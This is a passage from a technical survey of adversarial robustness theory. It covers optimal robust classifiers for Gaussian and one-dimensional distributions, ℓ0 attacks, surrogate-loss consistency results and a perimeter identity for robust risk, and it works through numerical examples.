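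An intermediate threshold is usually a better choice than either end of the frontier. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.00 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in robust risk with only a quarter of the full increase in standard risk. Standard risk is flat near its minimum, so the first moves away from the Bayes classifier barely increase it, while the last moves towards the optimal robust classifier barely reduce robust risk. A designer can also minimise the standard risk plus a chosen multiple of the robust risk. The solution is again a threshold along μ, although it generally has no closed formula.

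Class imbalance also affects how much robustness raises the standard risk. Without an adversary, unequal classes make the problem easier because a rule can favour the majority. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that the standard risk of the optimal robust classifier does not always fall as the classes become more unequal. The following values are for one-dimensional classes with means ±1, unit variance and a budget of 0.7.

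| Minority share | Bayes classifier, standard risk | Optimal robust classifier, standard risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 17.7% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

Moderate imbalance shifts the robust threshold so far that the rule misclassifies most of the minority class while that class is still large. When the minority's share is 10%, the rule misclassifies almost all of it, but the class contains few inputs. In this one-dimensional case, the standard risk is therefore highest at moderate imbalance whenever the budget exceeds half the distance from the origin to each mean. At smaller budgets, the standard risk is highest when the classes are equal in size, as it is without an adversary.

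A third class can make the optimal rule change abruptly with the class proportions, as in the model of Dobriban and colleagues. If a rule divides the space by two parallel boundaries, its region for the middle class must be more than 2ε wide to be useful, because the adversary can push every input out of a narrower one. Suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, the variances are 1, the outer classes are equally common and ε is 0.3. The best rule of this kind never predicts the middle class while that class's share is below about 41.5%, but just above that share it predicts the middle class in a region about 2.7 wide. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other kind of rule does better, but have proved this only when the middle class is sufficiently rare.

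### Attacks on a few coordinates

All the rules so far are linear, but linear rules fail against an adversary who can change a few coordinates by any amount. Researchers call this an ℓ0 attack, and the budget ε is the number of coordinates the adversary may change. Malware and text are natural examples, since an attacker may freely alter a few features. If a linear rule gives any weight to a coordinate, the adversary can change that coordinate enough to reverse the output, so a budget of one makes every linear rule no better than guessing.

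Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, propose a non-linear rule for two equally common classes. The rule first discards some coordinates chosen in advance. It then multiplies each remaining coordinate by its weight, removes the ε largest and the ε smallest products, and outputs the sign of the sum of the rest. Because the rule removes extreme values, an adversary can influence the sum only by giving the altered coordinates ordinary values.

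For d independent coordinates, each with unit variance and a mean of 1/√d, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 15.9% for every d. Delgosha and colleagues show that as d grows, the effect of an attack depends on whether the adversary can change more or fewer than about √d coordinates, up to logarithmic factors. Well below this threshold, their rule's robust risk approaches the standard risk of 15.9%, while well above it, no rule does better than guessing.

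A rough calculation explains the square root. The sum of all coordinates averages √d in the positive class and −√d in the negative class. If each altered coordinate can shift the sum only by about the size of ordinary noise, the adversary must alter on the order of √d coordinates to cancel the signal. The lower bound relies on an attack that makes the coordinates independent of the label. Each coordinate has almost the same distribution in both classes, so the adversary rarely has to change it. With a million coordinates, the adversary can remove all information about the label by altering each with a probability of about 0.0004, or about 400 coordinates on average.

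The positive half of this result is only asymptotic. With a million coordinates, the explicit bound of Delgosha and colleagues guarantees better-than-chance performance only if the adversary changes at most five of them. The rule may well tolerate more changes, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

Under ℓ0 attacks, it can also be better to discard a strong feature, whereas under ℓ∞ attacks the weak features are the harmful ones. Delgosha and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate has a mean of d^(−1/3) and all the others have means of order d^(−1/2). The first is the strongest single feature, yet their rule should drop it. Its share of the total information vanishes as d grows, but its large weight gives the adversary more influence over the sum. Their guarantee covers budgets up to about d^(1/3) with this coordinate and up to about √d without it.

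For independent coordinates, Delgosha and colleagues prove that their rule is asymptotically optimal if one chooses the coordinates well. For some choices of means, the robust risk rises gradually with the budget, without a sharp threshold, and the designer again has to trade standard accuracy for robustness.

### Adversarial perturbation and distribution shift

The Gaussian model also shows how adversarial training affects a classifier when the test data differ from the training data. In a standard example, most waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background and then fail on a waterbird photographed on land. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can increase this reliance.

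Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse when this happens. Each input has a core Gaussian feature, whose mean always follows the label, and a spurious one, whose mean follows the label in only a share ζ of the training data and half of the test data. To keep the analysis tractable, they find the best linear rule for the clean training data, perturb the data against that rule, and then find the best linear rule for the perturbed data. They compare the two rules on unperturbed test data.

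Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduce test accuracy when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and separates the classes better than the core feature. But ℓ∞ perturbations can increase test accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong and the core feature separates the classes better.

Soft-thresholding explains the two cases with strong correlation. Suppose the spurious feature always agrees with the label during training, both features have unit variance, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. The training data then form two ordinary Gaussian classes, and the perturbation subtracts 0.5 from each feature's mean, which shrinks the smaller mean by a larger proportion.

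| Core mean | Spurious mean | Weights without perturbation | Weights with perturbation | Test error without perturbation | Test error with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 46.1% | 47.8% |

An ℓ∞ adversary therefore pushes the rule towards whichever feature is already stronger, regardless of whether that feature will remain reliable.

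Wang and colleagues calculated their theoretical results for a budget of 0.01 and feature means between 0.5 and 3. In simulations with two-dimensional Gaussian data, standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, gave the same pattern as their two-stage version. They did not test the prediction on photographs, where it is hard to measure how well each feature separates the classes.

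## How the optimal boundary moves with the budget on a line, 2020 to 2024

When each input is a single number, one can find the optimal robust classifier for a wide range of densities, not only Gaussian ones. A classifier divides the line into regions with alternating labels, so finding the optimal one means choosing where to put the boundary points.

The existence of a best rule under attack needs proof, because choosing the best label separately at each point no longer works, and a sequence of ever better rules might approach a minimum risk that no rule reaches. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that some rule reaches the minimum if the unit ball of the adversary's norm is strictly convex or a polytope, which covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They also showed that in some optimal rule every point lies in, or on the edge of, a ball of radius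 ε with the same label throughout. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, proved a matching theorem for surrogate losses, and *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* used it to obtain a minimiser of the robust risk itself.

### Balancing the two sides of a boundary point

Let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the densities of the positive and negative classes, each multiplied by the frequency of its class. If p₊ and p₋ are continuous, they are equal at each boundary point of the Bayes classifier.

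Suppose a rule outputs +1 to the left of a boundary point b and −1 to the right, and every other boundary point is more than 2ε away. Near b, the robust errors are the positives above b − ε and the negatives below b + ε. Moving b to the right by a small distance h puts positives with probability p₊(b − ε)h out of the adversary's reach and brings negatives with probability p₋(b + ε)h within it. The derivative of the robust risk with respect to b is therefore

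p₋(b + ε) − p₊(b − ε)

and at an optimal boundary point it must be zero:

p₊(b − ε) = p₋(b + ε)

García Trillos and Murray (2020) derived this first-order condition in *Adversarial Classification*. It compares the densities at b − ε and b + ε instead of at b itself. If the +1 region is to the right of the boundary point b, the two points swap places in the condition.

The condition also holds where the robust risk is at a local maximum. Frank therefore adds a second-order condition, which applies when the densities are differentiable:

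p₋′(b + ε) − p₊′(b − ε) ≥ 0

For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance, the midpoint between the means satisfies the first-order condition whichever side is labeled +1. The second-order condition eliminates the rule with the labels reversed.

### Tracking the boundary from a budget of zero

García Trillos and Murray then let the budget grow. Differentiating the first-order condition with respect to ε gives an equation for the speed of the boundary point:

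db/dε = −[p₋′(b + ε) + p₊′(b − ε)] / [p₋′(b + ε) − p₊′(b − ε)]

The optimal boundary starts at the Bayes boundary. At ε = 0 the numerator is the slope of the total density, so the boundary first moves towards the side where inputs are sparser and fewer lie within the adversary's reach. The denominator is the second derivative of the robust risk, which is positive at a well-behaved minimum. If the +1 region is to the right of the boundary, the two classes swap roles in the formula.

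The boundary moves more slowly than the budget grows if the slopes of the two class densities have opposite signs there, and faster if they have the same sign. Both cases occur in an example from García Trillos and Murray. The classes are equally common, the positives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the negatives have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier outputs +1 between −2.57 and 1.24. At the right boundary, the positive density is falling and the negative density is rising, so the boundary moves outwards 0.73 times as fast as the budget grows. At the left boundary, both densities are rising, and the boundary moves outwards 2.6 times as fast as the budget grows. A budget of 0.1 shifts the two boundary points to −2.83 and 1.31.

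A rule whose boundary points satisfy these conditions might be only locally optimal. García Trillos and Murray prove that the tracked rule is globally optimal for all budgets up to some positive value. They assume that the densities are continuously differentiable and cross at finitely many points, where their slopes differ. Their proof pairs positives with negatives at most 2ε apart around each boundary point. This pairing gives a lower bound on the robust risk of any rule through the optimal transport formula, and the tracked rule's risk equals that bound.

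The tracking equation cannot remove a region, but García Trillos and Murray expect a region of the optimal rule to disappear when the paired stretches around two neighbouring boundary points grow until they meet.

### When two optimal rules count as the same

Listing every optimal rule requires a test for when two rules count as different. The usual test, which treats rules as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero, fails under adversarial perturbations. Frank instead calls two optimal robust classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if any labeling of the points where they disagree, combined with their shared labels elsewhere, is also optimal.

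In the earlier example with negatives between −1/4 and 1/4 and positives on either side, always outputting +1 is optimal at a budget of 1/8. Relabelling points between −1/8 and 1/8 in any pattern leaves the robust risk at 0.10. An adversary cannot move positives inside that interval, and even if all of it is labelled −1, the adversary can still move every negative except one at exactly 0 to a point labelled +1.

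Frank proves that, if the classes have densities, every optimal rule on a line is equivalent to one whose regions are all more than 2ε wide. A narrower region protects practically no inputs, so an optimal rule can do without it. In a rule with only wide regions, each boundary point can move a little without affecting the others, as the derivation of the first-order condition requires. The condition therefore holds for these rules at every budget, wherever the densities are continuous at the two points it compares.

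The optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal rules are equivalent. For classes with densities and a positive budget, this holds exactly when all optimal rules have the same robust error on the negatives.

Under the definition, equivalence may not be transitive for classes without densities. Suppose a negative at −1 and a positive at 1 each have probability 1/2, and the budget is 1. Outputting +1 for x > 0, for x ≥ 0 or everywhere gives the minimum robust risk of 1/2. The first rule is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not equivalent to the third, because a rule that outputs −1 at 0 and +1 on part of the interval between −2 and 0 would misclassify both inputs after perturbation.

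### Finding every optimal rule

Frank turns these results into a procedure for well-behaved densities on a line:

1. Find the points that satisfy the first-order condition, separately for left and right ends of +1 regions. Discard those that fail the second-order condition, and add any points where a jump in a density prevents the condition from applying.
2. Form every rule with boundary points from this list and regions more than 2ε wide, including the two constant rules.
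3. Work out which of these rules would be equivalent if they were optimal.
4. Compare the robust risks of the rest.

The third step is easy when the inputs fill an interval and both labels can occur at almost every point in it. Equivalent rules can then differ only at their boundary points and at places that no perturbed input can reach.

One of Frank's examples has the densities

p₋(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p₊(x) = (1 − x)/3 for x between −1 and 1

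Two thirds of the inputs are positive, and they are most common on the left. The Bayes boundary is at 1/3, with +1 to its left. For a boundary b of this kind, the first-order condition is (1 − b + ε)/3 = (1 + b + ε)/6, so

b = (1 + ε)/3

For a boundary with +1 on its right, the only solution is (1 − ε)/3, and it fails the second-order condition. For budgets below 1/2, this leaves the rule that outputs +1 to the left of b and the two constant rules. The first has a robust risk of

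(1 − b + ε)²/6 + (1 + b + ε)²/12 = (2/9)(1 + ε)²

where the first term counts positives and the second counts negatives. Always outputting +1 has a robust risk of 1/3 at every budget, and always outputting −1 has 2/3. The constant +1 rule becomes optimal when (1 + ε)² = 3/2, that is, at ε = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22. It stays optimal at all larger budgets.

| Budget ε | Boundary b | Standard risk with boundary at b | Robust risk with boundary at b | Robust risk of always +1 |
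|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 22.22% | 22.22% | 33.33% |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 22.25% | 26.89% | 33.33% |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 22.33% | 32.00% | 33.33% |
| 0.25 | 0.417 | 22.40% | 34.72% | 33.33% |

Moving the boundary barely reduces standard accuracy, since the standard risk exceeds the Bayes risk by only ε²/36. Nearly all of the loss comes from switching to the constant rule, which raises the standard risk from 22.4% to 33.3% at once. The minimum robust risk does not jump at the switch. At a budget of 0.25, a designer who kept the boundary would have a robust risk 1.4 percentage points above the minimum, but a standard risk 10.9 points lower than under the constant rule.

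The tracking equation does not reveal the switch. At a budget of 0.25 its solution is still (1 + ε)/3, even though that rule is only locally best there. Frank's procedure detects the switch only in its last step, which compares risks.

### Why the number of regions cannot grow

In that example the number of regions falls from two to one. Frank proves that a larger budget never increases the number of +1 regions or −1 regions if the classes have densities, the inputs fill an interval, and both labels can occur at almost every point. The count is for optimal rules whose regions are all more than 2ε wide.

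Suppose that at a budget ε₂ an optimal rule has a +1 region from a to b, well inside the range of the data. Relabelling the region −1 cannot lower the robust risk, so the positives it protects must be at least as numerous as the negatives it exposes:

∫ p₊ from a + ε₂ to b − ε₂ ≥ ∫ p₋ from a − ε₂ to b + ε₂

Replacing ε₂ with a smaller budget ε₁ increases the left side and decreases the right side. The region is then strictly worth having, so an optimal rule for ε₁ cannot output −1 throughout it. The same argument applies to −1 regions. Each region at ε₂ therefore contains a point that has the same label at ε₁, so from left to right, the rule for ε₁ must change label at least as often as the rule for ε₂.

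The argument has one exception, when both constant rules are optimal at the smaller budget. Both then remain optimal at every larger budget. This happens, for example, with two equally common Gaussian classes that the adversary can make identical.

Frank reports that Aiken and colleagues found in a 2022 manuscript that, under reasonable assumptions, the only abrupt changes as the budget grows are regions merging, a region vanishing, or an endpoint of a region jumping.

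### How far the boundary can move

In most of Frank's examples, the boundary of the optimal rule stays within ε of the Bayes boundary for as long as the optimal rule has one. Frank proves that some optimal rule has this property in two cases:

- The inputs are uniform on an interval, and η(x), the probability of the label +1 at x, is continuous and equals 1/2 at only finitely many points.
- The labels contain no noise, and the total density is continuous and positive on an interval.

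Staying this close limits the loss of standard accuracy. Suppose the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier both have M regions labelled +1, with matching ends at most ε apart, and neither p₊ nor p₋ exceeds K. Each of the 2M ends moves by at most ε, and relabelling the points it crosses adds at most K per unit of length to the standard risk. The total increase is therefore at most 2εMK, half the bound Frank states. The actual increase can be far smaller. In the example with sloping densities, there is a single boundary point and K = 2/3, so at a budget of 0.2 the same argument gives a bound of 13 percentage points, while the actual increase is 0.1 percentage points.

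Two Gaussian classes with the same mean behave differently. Let the positives have standard deviation 1 and the negatives 2, with both centred at 0 and equally common. The optimal rule outputs +1 between −b and b, where

b = [1.25ε + √(ε² + 1.04)] / 0.75

The first term alone makes b grow at least 1.67 times as fast as ε. Both densities decrease with distance from the centre, so the two slopes in the tracking equation have the same sign.

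| Rule at a budget of 0.5 | b | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 1.36 | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 2.35 | 38.9% | 45.5% |

The boundary has moved by 0.99, almost twice the budget. The Bayes classifier now has a higher robust risk than either constant rule, each of which has a risk of 50%. With these class sizes, a constant rule is never optimal. If the narrower class were the minority, always predicting the wider class would become optimal at a large enough budget.

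Class imbalance can have the same effect even when the variances are equal. In the earlier Gaussian example with means ±1 and a positive share of one fifth, a budget of 0.5 moved the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. The threshold moves more slowly than the budget until the budget reaches about 0.17. After that it moves faster, because the point where the rule evaluates the positive density has passed that density's peak.

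These cases are consistent with the result of Morris and colleagues that, for small budgets, the optimal boundary stays within a constant multiple of ε of the Bayes boundary. The result holds in any dimension but requires non-degenerate densities and a sufficiently smooth Bayes boundary. The constant may be larger than 1.

### Equally robust rules with different standard risk

Rules that share the lowest robust risk can have different standard risks. Frank gives an example in which this happens at every budget ε up to 1/3. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the label is +1 with probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at 0. If the boundary is at y, with |y| < ε, the density of positives at y + ε and the density of negatives at y − ε are both 3/8. The first-order condition therefore holds for every such y, and the robust risk stays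 at 1/4 + 3ε/4 as the boundary moves across this range.

At a budget of 0.2, every boundary between −0.2 and 0.2 gives a robust risk of 40%. The standard risk is 25% with the boundary at 0 and 30% at either end of the range. The Bayes classifier is one of the optimal robust classifiers, so optimal robustness doesn't require giving up accuracy on this distribution, but choosing a rule by robust risk alone could still lose five points of accuracy.

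These rules are not equivalent up to degeneracy, even though the Bayes classifier is unique. The label probabilities change suddenly at 0, which makes the robust risk flat. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) expresses the hope that, for sufficiently regular distributions with a unique Bayes classifier, the optimal robust classifier is unique when the budget is small.

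Rules with the same robust risk can also differ in standard risk. In the example with negatives in the middle interval, the optimal rule for budgets below 1/8 outputs −1 between −(1/4 − ε) and 1/4 − ε. Each boundary point moves inwards by exactly ε, so the rule misclassifies some of the negatives, which are sparser than the positives. From 1/8 upwards, the constant rule is optimal, but up to a budget of 1/4, a rule can still output −1 on the shrinking interval without raising its robust risk. Its standard risk is 0.4ε, which is 5% at a budget of 1/8 and 8% at 0.2, compared with 10% for the constant rule.

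Part of the trade-off reported earlier for this example therefore came from choosing the constant rule. At a budget of 1/8, the unavoidable loss of standard accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, not 10. Minimising robust risk alone gives no reason to prefer the more accurate rule, so a designer has to add standard risk as a second criterion.

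## When minimising a surrogate loss finds the optimal rule, 2020 to 2025

An optimal robust classifier makes the fewest errors under attack, but adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss. Whether this training finds the optimal rule depends on the loss, the data and the perturbation budget.

Without an adversary, they usually do. Let φ be the surrogate loss, so that an example costs φ(y f(x)). At an input whose label is +1 with probability η, a score of α has an expected loss of

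η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

For the logistic loss, the best score is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η > 1/2. Minimising the expected loss separately at each input therefore gives the Bayes classifier. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss has this property whenever its slope at zero is negative, as it is for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses.

A surrogate loss is consistent for a distribution if every sequence of score functions that drives the expected loss towards its minimum also drives the standard risk towards its minimum. A loss is simply called consistent if this holds for every distribution. Adversarial consistency replaces the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss, and standard risk with robust risk. The definitions use sequences because training only approaches the minimum.

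Adversarial training seemed a safe extension of the standard method because driving the expected worst-case loss to zero also drives the robust risk to zero. Any example that an adversary can get misclassified has a worst-case loss of at least φ(0), so the robust risk is at most the expected worst-case loss divided by φ(0). But if the classes overlap, the expected loss cannot reach zero, and the bound may be uninformative.

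From here on, the convention changes so that a score of exactly zero means the output −1. If a zero score counted as an error for both labels, minimising the logistic loss would fail to find the optimal rule even without an adversary, because the best score at η = 1/2 is zero. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier papers for counting zero scores that way.

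### Scores that shrink to zero

Meunier and colleagues showed that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives a version of their example with two equally common classes, both uniform on the interval from −ε to ε. The inputs carry no information about the label, so the lowest possible robust risk is 1/2, which either constant rule achieves.

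Now let the score be −1/n at the point 0 and 1/n everywhere else. Every input is within ε of both 0 and some other point, so the adversary can always produce the wrong sign, and the robust risk is 1 for every n.

The worst-case loss hardly registers this. Every example has a worst-case loss of φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. No function can do better than φ(0), because η is 1/2 everywhere and the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0) for a convex loss. The sequence therefore approaches the minimum loss while its robust risk stays at twice the minimum. The logistic loss gives these values:

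| Score function | Expected worst-case logistic loss | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.813 | 1/2 |
| 0.1, but −0.1 at the point 0 | 0.744 | 1 |
| 0.01, but −0.01 at the point 0 | 0.698 | 1 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 1/2 |

The third function has a lower loss than the first but twice the robust risk. A score that changes sign on short alternating intervals has the same effect, so the exceptional point is not essential.

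The exact minimiser, a score of zero everywhere, is an optimal robust classifier. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* therefore warns that comparing minimisers is not enough to establish consistency with an adversary, though it would be without one.

### Calibration at a single input

The first studies of the problem examined calibration, which is consistency at a single input. A loss is calibrated if, for fixed x and η, a nearly minimal worst-case loss at x implies a nearly minimal probability of robust error there. Calibration is always necessary for consistency. For standard risk it is also sufficient, because one can choose the score at each input separately, which is not possible under attack.

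Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, argued against convex losses for robust linear models. When both labels are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, which an adversary can most easily reverse. They recommended certain non-convex losses instead. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(α)) is non-convex and tolerates label noise, but it is not calibrated against an adversary.

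*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that many commonly used losses have no guarantee. Its positive results assume realisability, which roughly means that some available rule makes no robust errors.

Meunier and colleagues then gave a simple test for the case where every score function is allowed. A continuous loss that decreases, strictly so near zero, is calibrated against an adversary exactly when it is calibrated without one and a score of zero does not minimise

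½φ(α) + ½φ(−α)

Every convex loss fails this test. The sigmoid loss also fails, because its values at α and −α always add to 1, so every score minimises their average. The shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) passes when τ > 0. With τ = 1, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and approaches 1/2 for very large positive or negative scores. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that such shifted losses are also consistent.

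### Losses that work for every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture a year later in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. For a continuous loss that never increases and tends to zero at large scores, they proved that adversarial consistency holds exactly when

min over α of [ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ] < φ(0)

The shrinking-function example shows that the condition is necessary. The proof that it is sufficient uses the strongest attack, the pair of perturbed class distributions from the minimax theorem. As the worst-case loss approaches its minimum, the scores become nearly optimal for those two distributions. Under the condition, a score near zero is not nearly optimal for any η. Almost all the perturbed inputs therefore have scores well away from zero, where a small change in the score cannot change the output.

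Their main example is the ρ-margin loss,

φ(α) = min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ))

which is 1 for scores on the wrong side, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays there. In the example with two identical classes, the shrinking functions have a worst-case loss of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a loss of 1/2. Minimising this loss rules them out.

The ρ-margin loss also has an unusually strong guarantee:

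robust risk − lowest robust risk ≤ worst-case loss − lowest worst-case loss

The first step of the proof is that the loss is never below the error count, so the worst-case loss is at least the robust risk. The second is that, at any η, the lowest expected loss and the lowest probability of error both equal the smaller of η and 1 − η. The minimax theorems then give both problems the same minimum. So if training gets within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case loss, the robust risk is within one percentage point of its minimum.

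The loss is hard to minimise by gradient descent. It is flat for negative scores, so an example that the adversary can push well onto the wrong side contributes no gradient. Convex losses do not have this problem, so it is useful to know when minimising them finds the optimal rule.

### When convex losses are safe

Frank's *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows that, for a distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This means that if two optimal rules disagree on some points, any relabelling of those points is also optimal.

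The optimal rule is not unique when the strongest attack makes the two labels equally likely on a set of perturbed inputs with positive probability. At those inputs, a score of zero minimises a convex loss, and scores just above and just below zero give almost the same loss. The signs of the scores can therefore form any pattern there, including patterns that are not optimal.

For several distributions from earlier sections, the theorem gives the following budgets.

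| Distribution | Budgets at which convex losses are consistent |
|---|---|
| Equally common Gaussian classes with means ±1 and equal variances | below 1 |
| Equally common Gaussian classes with the same mean and standard deviations 1 and 2 | all |
| Sloping densities (1 + x)/6 and (1 − x)/3 | all except about 0.22 |
| Uniform inputs whose probability of +1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0 | none above zero |

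In the first case, an adversary with a budget of 1 or more can make the classes identical, and minimising the logistic loss then no longer rules out scores that change sign everywhere. For the sloping densities, whose classes are unequal in size, the only exception is the budget at which the optimal rule switches to a constant. Frank observed that when class sizes are unequal, uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets.

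The last case shows that minimising a surrogate loss can fail to find the optimal rule even when the budget is small. At a budget of 0.2, the logistic loss is lowest when the score is zero throughout the strip from −0.2 to 0.2, where all boundaries are equally good. Scores that switch sign over short distances within this strip can come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss, but their robust risk is 55% instead of the optimal 40%.

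If the classes are more than 2ε apart, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent, even for distributions without a density. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart image classes are in samples. If the classes are as far apart in the whole distribution, the choice of a convex loss cannot explain the poor robustness of trained networks, although failure to minimise that loss still could.

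The theorem concerns what a low loss guarantees and does not show that gradient descent finds the bad functions. Those functions may need many sign changes, which there is no reason to expect from a smooth network. A partial remedy is to choose the threshold on the score after training instead of fixing it at zero. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Li and Telgarsky proved in 2023 that a convex loss then does come with a bound on robust risk. In the example with identical classes, a threshold of 0.02 turns scores of ±0.01 into a constant rule, which lowers the robust risk from 1 to 1/2.

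### How fast the robust risk falls

If a surrogate loss is consistent, minimising it eventually brings the robust risk to its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds the excess robust risk, the amount by which the robust risk exceeds its minimum, in terms of the excess worst-case surrogate loss. The bounds depend on how close the strongest attack brings the two labels to being equally likely.

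If some rule has zero robust risk, the excess robust risk is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2, so a worst-case loss of 0.01 implies a robust risk of at most about 1.4%.

The next bound allows label noise. Let η* be the probability of the label +1 at a perturbed input under the strongest attack, and suppose that η* always differs from 1/2 by at least a. Let C(η) be the lowest expected loss at an input where the label is +1 with probability η. Then

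excess robust risk ≤ 2.62 × excess loss / (φ(0) − C(½ − a))

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. With a = 1/4, the multiplier is about 20 for the logistic loss and 5.2 for the hinge loss. With a = 0.05, the logistic multiplier is about 520. For a loss that satisfies Frank and Niles-Weed's condition, one can set a = 0, and the bound holds for every distribution.

The condition applies to the attacked data rather than the original data. In the example with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the original labels are never close to a tie, but any positive budget lets the adversary create one. If a gap of width 2δ separates the two halves of the data, the strongest attack for budgets up to δ is to leave the data unchanged, so the condition holds with a = 1/4.

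Gaussian classes don't satisfy any such condition, because some inputs are always almost equally likely to belong to either class. For equally common classes with means ±1 and unit variance, the strongest attack moves each mean towards the other by ε.

| Budget ε | Share of perturbed inputs with η* between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 68% |
| 1 | 100% |

Frank's third bound covers such cases. It applies whenever the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy, and it weakens as more of the perturbed inputs are close to a tie between the two classes. Without an adversary, the excess risk for the logistic loss is at most √(2 × excess loss). Under attack, the bound for Gaussian classes shrinks only as the fourth root of the excess loss, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the bound then requires reducing the excess loss about 16-fold, compared with 4-fold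 without an adversary.

The constants are also large. At a budget of 0.5 in the Gaussian example, the bound is uninformative until the excess logistic loss falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁸. It proves convergence but gives no usable estimate of the robust risk during training. Frank notes that some of the constants come from the method of proof, and it is an open question whether the bounds can be improved. The bounds also leave out the error from estimating the loss on a finite sample.

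### Linear rules on Gaussian data

A linear score cannot change sign back and forth, so a linear method cannot produce the functions in the counterexample. Dobriban and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and independent coordinates of equal variance. They show that if the rule has no constant term, minimising the worst-case version of any strictly decreasing loss gives the optimal robust weights for linear rules.

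With unit variances, the value of y w·x after the attack is normal with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖∗ and standard deviation ‖w‖2. Among weight vectors with the same ‖w‖2, only the mean differs, and a higher mean lowers both the robust risk and the expected value of every decreasing loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, minimising the logistic loss therefore leads to the same soft-thresholded means as minimising the 0-1 loss.

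If the classes are equally common, the result also holds for rules with a constant term, whose best value is zero. This does not contradict Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, who asked for a guarantee at every possible η. Dobriban and colleagues assume one family of distributions, whose symmetry ensures that the same direction minimises both the convex loss and the error count.

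## Robust risk as a penalty on the decision boundary, 2021 to 2026

Boundary risk measures how many correctly classified inputs lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary, so a longer boundary usually means a higher robust risk. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) expressed this relationship as an exact identity that holds for every rule, budget and distance.

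### The perimeter identity

Let A be the region where a rule outputs +1. Write p₋(S) for the probability that an input is negative and lies in S, and p₊(S) for the same with positives. The standard errors are the negatives inside A and the positives outside it. Under attack, the rule also loses the negatives that lie outside A but within ε of it, and the positives that lie inside A but within ε of its complement. Define

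Per_ε(A) = (1/ε) × [ p₋(outside A, within ε of A) + p₊(inside A, within ε of the outside) ]

Then

robust risk = standard risk + ε Per_ε(A)

The last term, the boundary risk, behaves like a length when divided by ε. A strip of width ε along a boundary of length L has an area of about εL, so the probability in the strip, divided by ε, is roughly L times the density of inputs there. Only correctly classified inputs count, because the others are errors already. Bungert and colleagues assume perturbations strictly shorter than ε, which avoids some technical problems and rarely matters otherwise.

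Suppose inputs are uniform on a unit square. The left third is positive, the right third is negative, and each label in the middle third is a fair coin flip. Any boundary that runs from top to bottom within the middle third gives a standard risk of 1/6. A straight vertical boundary has length 1 and classifies half the inputs near it correctly, so a perturbation budget of 0.01 adds a boundary risk of 0.01. A zigzag made of 45-degree segments has length 1.41 and adds about 0.014, so its robust risk is higher even though its standard risk is the same.

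Wiggles, spikes and small islands make the decision boundary larger, so a rule should have them only if they prevent enough errors on unperturbed inputs to offset the added penalty. For ℓ2 budgets, Bungert and colleagues prove that at least one optimal robust classifier has a boundary with a continuously changing tangent, even if the Bayes boundary is rough or the data are a finite sample. Other optimal rules may still be irregular.

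The penalty shares another property with ordinary perimeters. For any two regions A and B,

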